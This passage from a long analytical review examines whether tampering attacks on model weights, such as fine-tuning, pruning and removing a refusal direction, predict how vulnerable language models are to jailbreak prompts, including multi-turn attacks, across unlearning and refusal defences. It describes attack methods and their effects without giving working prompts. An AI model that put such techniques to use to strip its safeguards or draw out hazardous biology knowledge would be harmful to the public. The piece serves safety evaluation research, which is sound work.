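These exceptions probably matter little for deciding whether a model is safe, because evaluators don't need a tampering attack to discover that an uncensored model is dangerous, or that a model scoring 70% on hazardous biology knows a lot about it. But they show a limit of tampering attacks that could also affect suppressed models. The highest tampering score for any unlearned model was 71%, for ELM, the same as for the original model after tampering. Fine-tuning seems to restore what the model had before,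 and little more. If a future prompt both undid the unlearning and helped the model use its knowledge, the model might score 75%, a few points above its tampering score.

An evaluator could guard against this by also running the prompt attacks on the fine-tuned model, to see whether they add a few points there too, and reporting the highest score from any combination of attacks. This would still not give a strict bound, but it would remove one known reason the estimate could be too low.

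#### A whole conversation

Cascade is a proprietary *multi-turn* attack from Haize Labs, a company that tests AI systems. It sends a series of messages instead of a single prompt. Che and colleagues ran it on the refusal models and found that their tampering attacks did not tend to succeed more often than Cascade. But models on which Cascade succeeded more often tended to be more vulnerable to tampering.

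Che and colleagues explain the result by noting that Cascade is multi-turn and among the strongest attacks available, while their tampering attacks used single messages. A multi-turn attacker can start with a harmless question and choose the next message based on the model's response. The attacker may also get the model to commit to a line of discussion before asking for anything harmful.

The comparison was therefore uneven, but real users can hold conversations too, so a chatbot's worst-case vulnerability includes anything that a series of messages could elicit. A tampering test with single messages leaves this out, even if the tampering is severe. A fairer comparison would use Cascade on both the ordinary model and a fine-tuned copy of it. If the fine-tuned copy complied more often, the estimate would be conservative for conversations as well.

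In *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper (2025) makes a broader claim than these results support. Citing four sources, he argues that fine-tuning is empirically at least as good as any other way to elicit a model's harmful capabilities, even those hidden behind an unknown trigger. The Cascade result from his own study is evidence against this general claim, at least for the short, single-message tests the team ran.

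Fine-tuning did less well relative to prompt attacks as those attacks became less familiar or more sophisticated. It fell short of the five public attacks on one model in 65, of the secret attack on five in 65, and apparently of Cascade more often than not, if that is what "did not tend to exceed" means. The comparison is rough because Cascade was used on the refusal models and the secret attack on the unlearned ones. The pattern is still worrying, because the attacks that concern evaluators most are probably more like Cascade than like a short GCG search.

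### How much can 65 models show?

Suppose for a moment that the 65 models were independent draws from some large population of unlearned models. Fine-tuning fell short on one of them, a rate of 1.5%. The true rate in the population could be higher, and the team might just have been lucky. A standard way to allow for luck is to find the highest failure rate p at which one failure or none would still turn up 5% of the time. This means solving

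(1 − p)^65 + 65p(1 − p)^64 = 0.05.

The first term is the chance of no failures and the second is the chance of exactly one. The solution is p ≈ 0.07, so with 95% confidence, fine-tuning would do worse than the best of these five prompt attacks on at most about 7% of such models. For the secret attack, the same calculation with five failures gives a limit of about 15.5%.

These limits are too low because the models are not independent. The eight checkpoints of a method come from a single training run, so the fifth is the fourth with a little more training. If fine-tuning easily undoes RMU at the fourth checkpoint, it will very likely undo it at the fifth, and the second result adds little information. The 65th model is not independent either, since it is another version of TAR. Che and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their data points are not independent, so they do not use their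 p-values as formal tests.

The most cautious approach is to count each method only once. In the table above, the best tampering attack beat the best prompt attack for all eight methods. Eight successes in a row would still happen 5% of the time if

(1 − p)^8 = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 0.31. So even with no failures at all, the data would be compatible with tampering falling short on almost a third of new unlearning methods. A stricter standard counts a method as a failure if fine-tuning fell short on any of its checkpoints. The one exception among the 65 then makes one failure in eight, and the limit rises to about 47%.

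The realistic figure lies somewhere between 7% and these higher limits. Statisticians often estimate the effective size of a grouped sample as

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of observations, m is the number in each group and ρ is the correlation between members of the same group. With 64 checkpoints in groups of eight, a correlation of 0.5 gives an effective sample of about 14. Even with no failures, 14 independent models would allow a true failure rate of about 19%. The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, and the published totals are not enough to work out the real value.

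The eight methods may not be independent cases. RMU + LAT is a variant of RMU, and several of the other methods also work by disturbing activations on hazardous text. The team chose methods that were prominent at the time, not a random sample of the methods developers might use. The refusal experiments don't help much. They add eight successes on eight refusal-trained models, which on their own would again allow a failure rate of up to 31%, and several of those models use closely related training.

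These percentages describe how often fine-tuning would fall short of the study's five prompt attacks on models like those it tested. They are not the chance that some future prompt will beat the tampering score. A stronger prompt attack could beat that score on many more models, and testing another thousand checkpoints against the same five attacks would not reveal this.

The percentages also don't show how large each failure is. A count of 64 out of 65 would be the same whether a prompt attack beat fine-tuning by 1 point or by 30. An evaluator could allow for a 1-point gap by adding a small margin to the estimate, but a 30-point gap would make the estimate badly misleading.

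All the models also come from the same base model, so the study can't show whether its result would hold for a different one. Che and colleagues acknowledge that other models may behave differently. Pooling results from other studies wouldn't yet settle the question, because *TamperBench* reports that researchers use different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success. Until more of them run the same prompt and tampering attacks on several families of models, pooled results would mix failures of the estimate with differences in how each team tested it.

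## Does tampering success rise and fall with prompt-attack success across defences?

To choose between two defences, an evaluator needs to know which one leaves a model more vulnerable to prompts. A cautious estimate doesn't show this if it is high for both. In Che and colleagues' experiments, adversarial fine-tuning (LoRA or full-parameter training on biology papers) usually recovered more than the prompt attacks did. But embedding perturbation, latent perturbation, pruning and benign fine-tuning, rather than adversarial fine-tuning, were the attacks whose success tended to rise and fall with that of prompts.

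A strong attack can hide the differences between models by succeeding on nearly all of them. Tampering brought seven of the eight best unlearned models to between 57% and 71% on WMDP-Bio. *TamperBench* reports even less variation among open-weight models. It ran nine tampering attacks, searched for the most harmful settings of each attack on each model, and graded the answers from 0 to 1 with StrongReject. Among undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the most harmful attack on each model scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Gaps that small could easily come from chance, so they are a poor guide to which model is easiest to attack. The embedding attack was comparatively mild on models of this size, so it leaves more room for differences between them to show.

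### Which attacks succeed on the same models

The correlation coefficient r measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It is 1 if the scores fall exactly on a rising line, 0 if there is no linear trend, and −1 if they fall exactly on a falling line. Across the 65 unlearned models, every pair of the five prompt attacks had an r between 0.78 and 0.97. The tampering attacks correlated more weakly and less consistently with the prompt attacks and with each other.

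The prompt attacks' success rates correlate partly because the attacks are similar. GCG and AutoPrompt, which search for tokens in almost the same way, correlated at 0.88. A new kind of prompt attack might correlate less with these five.

Che and colleagues also sorted the attacks into groups by repeatedly merging those with the most similar results. Attacks that work in similar ways mostly ended up together, with two exceptions. Pruning and benign fine-tuning joined the prompt attacks that use no gradients (BEAST, PAIR and the hand-written prompt). LoRA fine-tuning and full-parameter fine-tuning differed more from each other than latent attacks did from prompt attacks.

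Pruning resembles a prompt attack, which is odd because pruning has no harmful target. Perhaps pruning and benign fine-tuning both measure how easily the suppression fails when something disturbs the model, as an awkward prompt does. Adversarial fine-tuning may mostly measure whether the knowledge is still in the weights, and in most of these models it was. Nobody has tested this idea, but it would explain why the most powerful attack doesn't predict the ranking best. In his talk, Casper suggests pruning as a numerical proxy for prompt attacks that the evaluator doesn't know about.

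### What three components explain

Each of the 65 models has 11 scores, one per attack. Principal component analysis tests whether a few combinations of these scores, called components, can approximately reproduce all 11. Che and colleagues found that three components explain 89% of the variation, and they conclude that the attacks exploit models through related mechanisms. Casper more cautiously calls this some evidence that the attacks use common circuitry.

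The 89% is weaker evidence than it looks. The analysis counts variation in accuracy points, so attacks with widely varying results dominate it. Che and colleagues centred the scores and gave more weight to models with high unlearning scores, but they describe no step that puts the attacks on a common scale. Suppose that the 11 attacks were completely unrelated, that two of them had a standard deviation of 15 points across models, and that the other nine had one of 3 points. The total variance would be

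2 × 15² + 9 × 3² = 531,

and the three largest components would explain (225 + 225 + 9) ÷ 531, or 86% of it. These spreads are invented, but the real ones may be similarly unequal, since fine-tuning recovered tens of points from many models while prompts often recovered only a few. The first component in the real data also mainly separates the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks from the rest.

The pairwise correlations don't have this problem, because r doesn't depend on differences in spread. In an appendix, Che and colleagues interpret the weaker correlations of tampering attacks as a sign that these attacks probe different mechanisms from prompts. This seems to conflict with their conclusion from the three components. Both can be true if the mechanisms probed by prompts and tampering partly overlap, but then the overlap has to be measured for each attack.

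### How much comes from the starting accuracy?

No attack can restore much knowledge to an early checkpoint in a training run because little has been lost yet, but every attack has more to restore at later checkpoints. Some of the correlation across the 65 models could therefore reflect how far the training had gone, which an evaluator can see from the ordinary test score without running any attacks.

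Measuring success as a gain adds to the problem, because the tampering and prompt gains are both measured from the same starting accuracy. If fine-tuning brings every model to 65% accuracy and prompts bring every model to 45%, a model that starts at 30% gains 35 points from fine-tuning and 15 from prompts, while a model that starts at 40% gains 25 and 5. The two gains correlate perfectly, even though each attack brings both models to the same accuracy.

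Comparing models within a single stage of training, or comparing accuracy after the attacks instead of the gain in accuracy, would show how much of the correlation remains. Che and colleagues have released their 64 models, so other researchers could make these comparisons. They could also make a smaller comparison using the published results for the best model from each method.

### Ranking the eight methods

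The numbers in brackets in the table rank these eight models by how vulnerable they look, with 1 for the most vulnerable. Tied models share the average of their ranks.

| Method | Accuracy after best prompt attack | Accuracy after best tampering attack | Points gained from prompts | Points gained from tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 27% (8) | 67% (2) | 2 (4.5) | 42 (2) |
| RMU | 34% (3) | 57% (7) | 8 (2) | 31 (7) |
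| RMU + LAT | 39% (1) | 64% (5.5) | 7 (3) | 32 (6) |
| RepNoise | 30% (5) | 65% (4) | 1 (7) | 36 (4) |
| ELM | 38% (2) | 71% (1) | 14 (1) | 47 (1) |
| RR | 28% (7) | 66% (3) | 2 (4.5) | 40 (3) |
| TAR | 29% (6) | 36% (8) | 1 (7) | 8 (8) |
| PB&J | 32% (4) | 64% (5.5) | 1 (7) | 33 (5) |

Spearman's rank correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to ranks. If a is a model's rank under prompts and b its rank under tampering, and 4.5 is the average rank, then

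ρ = Σ(a − 4.5)(b − 4.5) ÷ √[Σ(a − 4.5)² × Σ(b − 4.5)²].

The correlation is −6.5 ÷ √(42 × 41.5), or about −0.16, for accuracy after the attacks, and 12.5 ÷ √(39.5 × 42), or about 0.31, for the gains. Subtracting the starting accuracy raises the correlation, as the invented example suggests, although a difference of this size could be chance.

The disagreement affects which defence a developer would choose. RMU looks safer than representation rerouting (RR) by accuracy after tampering (57% for RMU, 66% for RR), but RR looks safer under the best prompt attack (34% for RMU, 28% for RR).

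Eight data points are too few to tell whether a correlation exists among unlearning methods in general. To be significant at the usual 5% level, ρ would have to be above about 0.74 or below about −0.74. A rough 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 0.8 for the correlation of 0.31, and from −0.8 to 0.6 for the correlation of −0.16. Both intervals include zero and fairly strong correlations. Removing just one method, ELM, also lowers the correlation of the gains from 0.31 to −0.06. Three of the prompt gains are only 1 point, so their ranking means little.

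The example also treats all eight models equally, whereas Che and colleagues gave little weight to GradDiff and TAR, which often had trouble writing fluent text. Even without those two, the correlations are weak (−0.23 for accuracy and 0.06 for gains). But the table uses the most successful of six tampering attacks, and a ranking by pruning alone might agree better with the prompt-attack results.

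### Attacks the team had not seen

Tampering success correlated more weakly with the success of the UK AI Security Institute's secret prompt attack than with that of the five public attacks. Of the four candidate proxies, pruning and benign fine-tuning still correlated clearly with the secret attack, but embedding and latent perturbation no longer did. This was the team's first test of the proxies on an unfamiliar attack. Pruning and benign fine-tuning have now passed tests on both the public and secret attacks, but both tests used the same 65 related models.

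The refusal experiments are inconclusive. Che and colleagues found no reliable correlation between tampering success and the success of the best of five prompt attacks across their nine refusal models. With nine models, r must exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so they could have missed a moderate correlation. Three components explain 96% of the variation among these models, but nine models can yield at most eight components even if the attacks are unrelated.

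Yet tampering success did rise and fall with the success of the multi-turn attack Cascade across the same nine models. Cascade may have been strong enough to reveal differences between models that the single prompts missed. If so, tampering might predict the strongest prompt attacks better than ordinary ones, which is what an evaluator would want. But the uncensored model may instead account for much of the correlation. Attacks can add little to its already high compliance, and one model with small gains on both measures can create much of a correlation among nine. Repeating the analysis without that model would help to separate the two explanations, though it would leave only eight models.

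### Is there a shared mechanism?

If prompt attacks and tampering exploit the same weakness inside a model, the correlation between their success rates is more likely to hold for future attacks. Correlation alone can't show that they share a weakness, so experiments that change a model and measure the effect provide better evidence.

#### Training against tampering

Latent adversarial training trains a model to withstand latent-space attacks. If it also protects the model against prompts it has never seen, the two kinds of attack must have something in common. Casper and colleagues found that the method produced large gains in an image classifier, which they tested against 18 held-out kinds of attack. The gains in a text classifier were only about 1% on a measure combining robustness and ordinary performance, and they did not test jailbreaks.

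*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared two copies of the smallest Llama 3 chat model. One received additional refusal training, and the other received the same training plus attacks on its embeddings and activations. PAIR, a prompt attack, succeeded on 14.3% of requests against the first copy and 3.3% against the second. GCG, another prompt attack, succeeded on 3.9% and 0.9% respectively. Neither prompt attack was used in the training.

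On a Llama 2 model, training against tampering matched or beat R2D2, which trains directly on prompt suffixes from the GCG attack, on all but one measure. It also used over 700 times fewer passes through the model. This is good evidence that vulnerability to tampering and vulnerability to prompts are linked.

The link also appears in unlearning. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained a model to forget Harry Potter, adding latent attacks to the training lowered its familiarity with the books under jailbreak prompts from 0.066 to 0.034, compared with 0.463 for the original model. In other experiments, they trained models to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, then fine-tuned each model repeatedly on the same two examples. On average, this recovered 75% of the lost accuracy after ordinary unlearning and still recovered 60% when latent attacks had been added. Training against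 latent attacks therefore also helped somewhat against fine-tuning.

They say their results support, but do not confirm, the idea that latent adversarial training removes the circuitry behind unwanted behaviour. The training could instead strengthen several separate safeguards.

#### The refusal direction

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, where they studied how prompt attacks affect activations. They averaged a model's activations over 500 harmful requests and over 500 harmless ones. The difference between the averages is a direction in activation space called the *refusal feature*. Removing it from the activations is a tampering attack that makes models comply with harmful requests.

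They then took successful jailbreaks from GCG, PAIR, a genetic search called AutoDAN and a set of human-written templates. In three models, all four kinds of jailbreak shifted the activations against the refusal feature much more than chance would explain, which is roughly what the tampering attack does. When they reset only that feature to its usual value for harmful requests, the jailbreaks stopped working.

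The reset is a less decisive test than it seems. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that strengthening this direction can itself induce refusals. Restoring it might therefore stop a jailbreak that worked in some other way. But that objection does not explain why four such different attacks all pushed the activations in the same direction.

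The finding applies only to refusal. Unlearning targets the knowledge itself, so there may be no single direction that both prompts and tampering remove. Most of the correlations in the study by Che and colleagues come from unlearned models, so the best evidence of a correlation comes from a different kind of defence than the best evidence of a shared mechanism.

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, by Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), offers broader but less direct support. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open-weight models and measured how similarly each pair of models represents harmless prompts. When two models' representations were very similar, a jailbreak's strength on one always predicted its success on the other well. Training one model to imitate another's harmless answers also made jailbreaks transfer better between them. Weaknesses to prompts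 therefore seem to lie partly in a model's general representations, which tampering also disturbs.

But this study included no tampering attacks. It also gives a reason for caution about the 65 unlearned models. They all descend from one Llama 3 model, so they probably share many of their representations, and the results of different attacks may agree more closely across them than across unrelated models.

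#### Same harm, different routes

Fine-tuning fits the idea of a shared mechanism least well. In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two versions of a Llama 2 chat model. They trained one on ten harmful requests with full answers, and the other on ten examples that gave the model a new identity and taught it to open its replies with a self-introduction. Both attacks raised the average harmfulness of its answers from about 1 to about 4.5 on a five-point scale.

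The attacks affected the model's activations differently. In the original model, activations differed clearly between harmful and harmless requests from about layer 14 of 32 onwards. After training on harmful answers, that signal weakened sharply above layer 19. The identity attack left the signal almost intact, yet the model still answered harmful requests. The identity attack also shifted activations at right angles to the direction that marks harm, whereas the jailbreaks studied by Yu and colleagues pushed activations against a very similar direction.

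On this evidence, a defence that protects the harm signal could block those jailbreaks but do little against the identity attack. The identity attack's success would then be a poor guide to the model's vulnerability to prompts. Leong and colleagues tested only one model and two attacks, and they did not run prompt attacks. Still, their result shows that two tampering attacks with equal scores can exploit different weaknesses. Che and colleagues cite this result as a limitation of their own approach.

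Published defences already show something like this break between prompts and fine-tuning. *TamperBench* includes five defended versions of the smallest Llama 3 chat model, including one that uses latent adversarial training and one that uses the training Yu and colleagues developed from the refusal feature. Both kinds of training make models more robust to prompts, but neither reduced the harm that tampering could bring out. Two of the other three defences did, but only partially. Ranking models by their worst tampering score would probably miss most of the protection that both kinds of training give against prompts.

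Training a model against attacks on its activations does not always protect it from other attacks of that kind. Abbas and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each of three Llama 2 models from that model's own activations, then removed it. The model with latent adversarial training then refused 17% of harmful requests, compared with 20% for the ordinary chat model and 38% for a model trained against embedding attacks. The gap between 17% and 20% could be chance, but latent adversarial training clearly had not protected the model against this attack. One reason may be that it had concentrated refusal in fewer directions, which makes refusal easier to find and remove. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the difference between harmful and harmless requests, up from 54% in the ordinary model.

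Whether tampering success rises and falls with prompt-attack success therefore depends on the defence as well as the attack. Across the unlearned models, the success of latent perturbations rose and fell with that of the public prompt attacks, but training a defence against such perturbations can change this relationship. Evaluators would need to recheck the correlation for new types of defence.

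### From one biology test to another

A proxy might also have to predict performance on a task other than WMDP-Bio, which evaluators care about mainly as a sign of what a model could help someone do. Che and colleagues used the UK AI Security Institute's separate test of hazardous biology capabilities to see how far their results generalise.

Without any tampering, the 65 models' scores on the two tests correlated at 0.64, so WMDP-Bio scores account for about 41% (0.64 squared) of the variation in scores on the institute's test. The team subtracted that part and tested whether tampering success on WMDP-Bio could predict the rest. The correlations were weak for most attacks, though pruning and benign fine-tuning again predicted it better than the others.

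Tampering results on WMDP-Bio thus helped somewhat in predicting how a new prompt attack would do on the same questions, but much less in predicting results on a new set of questions on the same subject. This test is demanding because tampering had to add something to what ordinary accuracy already predicts. It is also close to what an evaluator would need, since an evaluator has no reason to tamper with a model to learn what its ordinary test score already shows. To estimate how a model would do on the institute's test under attack, it is safer to measure the tampered model on that test directly.

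## What does tampering add to cheaper ways of predicting robustness?

A tampering score that correlates with vulnerability to prompt attacks is useful only if it adds information that easier tests don't provide. The easiest test is to send a model harmful requests without an attack and count how many it answers. In a study of 33 open models, this test ranked the models by vulnerability better than a tampering attack did, provided the testers used at least 50 requests. In Che and colleagues' experiments, adding tampering results to prompt-attack results only modestly improved predictions of how well the worst prompt attack would work.

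### Predicting six attacks from one quick test

The study of 33 models, *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025), aimed to estimate how a model would do against attacks that take a lot of compute, without running them. To check their estimates, the researchers also ran the attacks. For each of 300 harmful requests, six attack methods produced 727 prompts: 250 from GCG, 200 from AmpleGCG (a model trained to write GCG-style suffixes), 112 from human-written templates, 100 from AutoDAN, 40 from BEAST and 25 from PAIR. The attack succeeded on a request if any of the 727 prompts drew an answer that two automated judges both rated harmful. In total, this took more than 7 million attempts.

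Three quick tests served as comparisons for the results: an embedding-space attack; *prefilling*, in which the tester writes an affirmative opening for the model's reply and lets the model continue; and the plain request, with one answer per request. Only the embedding attack involves tampering, because the other two change only text.

Across model families, the rank correlation with the six-attack result was 0.94 for plain requests, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two tests. Plain requests put about 91% of model pairs in the same order as the six attacks did (Kendall's τ = 0.83).

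Plain requests were much worse at measuring how much the models differed. They generally succeeded less than 5% of the time, except on models that the six attacks broke almost every time, so the results do not lie near a straight line. Among versions of Llama 3, plain requests ranked the models at least as well as the other two tests did, but their linear correlation was only 0.62, lower than for either of the others. An embedding attack would therefore be better for estimating the success rate of the six attacks.

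The best correlations Beyer and colleagues highlight are 0.87 (linear) and 0.94 (rank). They give 0.86 and 0.97 in the abstract of a workshop version, but the difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

They also tested whether the quick tests could identify the safest checkpoint during defence training. All three tests followed the six-attack result closely as training progressed. One of these experiments is reported inconsistently, because the text gives plain requests a significantly better rank correlation but a caption describes all three tests as similar. Another experiment had only four checkpoints. These experiments show that a quick test can track a single training run, but not which test tracks it best.

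### Why plain requests need large samples

With fewer than 50 requests, the embedding attack ranked the models better than plain requests did. Beyer and colleagues explain that a robust model answers so few plain harmful requests that a small sample often includes none it will answer. Suppose one model answers 1% of these requests and another answers 4%. With 20 requests, the first model has a 0.99^20, or 82%, chance of giving no harmful answers, and the second has a 0.96^20, or 44%, chance. The two would tie at zero in 36% of tests. With 300 requests, the expected numbers of harmful answers are 3 and 12, a large enough difference to usually rank the models correctly.

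Testing a more robust model with plain requests takes a larger sample. If a model answers one plain request in 10,000, a test with 300 requests will almost always find nothing. An embedding attack still gives a measurable result for such a model, but on weakly defended models it can have the opposite problem and succeed nearly every time.

A developer can also easily make a plain test misleading by accident. Refusal training uses plain harmful requests, so it can push the plain success rate to zero without making the model equally resistant to jailbreaks. The study by Beyer and colleagues includes several models with defences of this general kind, and the ranking held up well, but it might hold up less well for a defence that concentrates on plain requests.

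For unlearned models, the equivalent of a plain request is an ordinary test question. Among the eight best unlearned models of Che and colleagues, ordinary WMDP-Bio accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.31 with accuracy after the best prompt attack, compared with −0.16 for accuracy after the best tampering attack. Part of the 0.31 correlation is built in, because the prompt attacks start from ordinary accuracy, and eight models are too few to show that the two correlations really differ. But these results provide no evidence that the strongest tampering attack predicts how unlearned models rank under prompt attacks better than the ordinary test does.

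### Adding tampering to prompt attacks

Evaluators can use both kinds of attack together. Che and colleagues considered an evaluator who has run a few attacks on a new model and wants to predict the gain from the most successful of six prompt attacks, including the secret one from the UK AI Security Institute. They used linear regression to predict this gain from a weighted sum of the gains from the attacks already run.

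To imitate an unfamiliar defence, they set aside every model trained with one unlearning method, fitted the weights on the rest, and predicted the results for the models set aside. They repeated this for each method. In the main comparison, they also excluded one prompt attack at a time from the predictors, to imitate an attack that the evaluator doesn't have.

They measured the fit as

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) ÷ (mean squared distance from the training average).

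An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means the regression does no better than predicting the training average for every model. With four attacks as predictors, the fit rose from 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks to 0.83 when they could include tampering attacks. The main text labels these figures r, the correlation coefficient, but they are probably R², because the appendix uses that label, gives its formula and reports gains of 0.05 to 0.1. Which label is right matters little in practice, since the typical prediction error falls by about 14% if the figures are R² and about 13% if they are r.

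#### Choosing the best of many combinations

Part of this gain may come from how Che and colleagues chose the predictors. They compared the best combination of prompt attacks with the best combination of any attacks. They had excluded one prompt attack, leaving five, so there were only 5 ways to choose four predictors. Adding the six tampering attacks raises that to 330. These include the original 5, so the best fit could not get worse. With only 65 related models, one of the extra 325 combinations could easily fit better by luck. It would be fairer to choose the combination using some unlearning methods and measure its fit on others.

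Che and colleagues also list the five combinations of three attacks with the smallest prediction errors, and point out that each contains at least one tampering attack. The list is only weak evidence that combining tampering and prompt attacks improves predictions, because 200 of the 220 possible combinations contain a tampering attack. If the combinations had been ranked at random, all of the top five would still include one about 62% of the time. Each of the five also contains at least one prompt attack, but this is equally likely by chance, since there are six attacks of each kind.

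The prediction errors are also fairly large. The table gives the smallest as 0.0453%, but the scores are fractions elsewhere, so this almost certainly means 4.5 percentage points. The best of the five public prompt attacks raised accuracy by only 4.5 points on average across the eight best unlearned models. For models like these, the typical error could be as large as the gain the evaluator wants to predict, although Che and colleagues call such predictions very accurate.

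#### The average attack and the unfamiliar attack

Tampering did not consistently help predict the success of prompt attacks in general, as opposed to the success of the most effective one. Che and colleagues suggest that prompt attacks work in such similar ways that they already predict one another well on average. An evaluator who cares about the worst case could accept this, but the evidence for tampering's added value then rests on predicting the most effective attack, which is the comparison most exposed to lucky choices.

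They think their test understates the value of tampering. GCG and AutoPrompt were the two most effective prompt attacks, and they tended to succeed on the same models, so when the test withheld one, the other was often available as a close substitute. A truly new attack might have no such substitute. Known prompt attacks would then predict it less well, and tampering would add more.

This is plausible, but it shows only that prompt attacks would become worse predictors. Tampering could also become a worse predictor, as it did with the institute's secret attack. To test the argument, researchers could withhold whole groups of similar prompt attacks instead of withholding one attack at a time.

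### What the attacks cost

Tampering takes much less compute than most automated prompt attacks. Che and colleagues counted how many times they ran the model forwards, to compute an output, and backwards, to compute gradients, while developing each attack.

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 5,120–25,600 | 10–50 |
| AutoPrompt | 2,560–12,800 | 10–50 |
| PAIR | 1,920 | 0 |
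| BEAST | 630 | 0 |
| Hand-written prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Embedding perturbation | 600 | 600 |
| Latent perturbation | 600 | 600 |
| Pruning | 224 | 0 |
| Each kind of fine-tuning | 1–16 | 1–16 |

The compute per pass varies because the attacks process different amounts of text. One fine-tuning step can cover 64 passages of up to 512 tokens each. The range for fine-tuning also leaves out the longer runs in the study's settings, which go up to 50 steps. Even so, fine-tuning needs far fewer passes than any of the automated prompt attacks. The hand-written prompt requires no compute, but a person had to write it and refine it by trial and error.

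Beyer and colleagues measured time instead. On one H100, a processor widely used for AI, the six prompt attacks together took an average of 1,731 seconds per request. An embedding attack took about 5 seconds, and a plain or prefilled request took 1 second. For 300 requests, the full set of prompt attacks would take six days, the embedding attack 25 minutes, and plain requests 5 minutes.

Replacing the six attacks with any of the quick tests therefore saves nearly all of the time. Skipping the embedding attack saves only another 20 minutes, which hardly matters. Access matters more, because tampering requires the model's weights and an outside evaluator of a closed model often has only a chat interface. An evaluator who has the weights has time to run both tests.

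### Comparing a new model with familiar ones

The embedding attack had its clearest advantage when there were few requests. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) predict vulnerability well with few prompts and without access to weights. They convert each model's responses to the same prompts into vectors and measure how far apart the models are. They predict a new model's vulnerability from the known vulnerability of models that respond similarly, then combine this prediction with a count of how often the new model failed on the same prompts.

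The study tested 79 models, using 50 to make predictions about the other 29. The task was to identify the most vulnerable quarter, scored on a measure where a perfect method gets 1 and random guessing gets about 0.25. The combined method scored 0.84 with 10 prompts and 0.94 with 50. A full evaluation uses 2,622 prompts.

The comparison with other models helped mainly when there were very few prompts. With 5 prompts, the combined method's average error in the predicted success rate was 5.2 percentage points lower than that of counting failures alone. The reduction was 2.4 points with 10 prompts and 0.3 points with 50, so an evaluator who can run 50 prompts has little reason to do more than count failures.

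Responses to harmless prompts also helped predict a model's vulnerability, so a tester could get a rough estimate without asking for anything dangerous. But Helm and colleagues predicted success on a fixed collection of attack prompts that had not been optimised against the model being tested. A search aimed at one model might find weaknesses that its neighbours don't share, and a model with a new kind of defence might have no close neighbours.

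### Asking the same question many times

Beyer and colleagues generated only one answer to each prompt, always choosing the most likely next token. Chatbots usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on another. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 plain harmful requests to five models. When they took the single most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them and Qwen to 64%.

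Repeated sampling can thus separate models that look the same in a plain test, but it also magnifies the automated judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would find at least one "harmful" answer for 63% of requests even if the model never gave one. The high percentages therefore need checking, though a constant error rate could not by itself explain why some models scored far lower than others.

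Sampling 10,000 answers is expensive, and here tampering helps in a different way. Angell and colleagues add a vector to the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from this altered copy, and correct for the alteration. If the original model gives answer x with probability p(x) and the altered copy gives it with probability q(x), the estimate is

the average of h(x) × p(x) ÷ q(x) over the sampled answers,

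where h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the altered copy is 10,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer. Each time that answer appears, it counts as only one ten-thousandth of a harmful answer. The method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

The altered copy's failure rate would greatly overstate the risk, but the correction removes this exaggeration and gives an estimate for the original model on a particular prompt. The estimate does not bound the failure rate on other prompts, which can be much higher. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each request 25 times without trying to jailbreak anything. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%.

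#### Extending the count

An attacker can also vary the prompt on each attempt. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict how many requests an attack will break in N attempts per request from a smaller number of attempts, n. If A(n) is the share of requests broken within n attempts, their preferred formula is

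A(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − A(n)) × (n ÷ N)^α.

The number α, estimated from the results so far, describes how quickly the attack breaks the remaining requests. If an attack breaks 60% of requests in 100 attempts and α is 0.2, the formula predicts that the attack will break about 75% in 1,000.

Predictions of the result of 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts per request, were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which assumes that a request will never succeed if its first 100 attempts failed, was off by an average of 12.04 points. Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly changing letters and capitalisation was less effective than a trained suffix generator on the first attempt, but more effective by the fifteenth.

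This prediction is much more accurate than any that a tampering score has provided, but it covers only further attempts with the same attack. The formula also approaches 100% for every model as N grows, so it would give every model the same score against an unlimited attacker. It cannot distinguish a request that nobody could ever break from one that takes a very long time to break.

### Forecasting the worst prompt in a larger sample

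Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, come closer to predicting a worst case. They estimate how dangerous the worst prompt will be among, say, 100,000 when they have tested only 1,000. For each tested prompt, they compute the probability p of a harmful output and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts with a score above ψ, then for the highest scores

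log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

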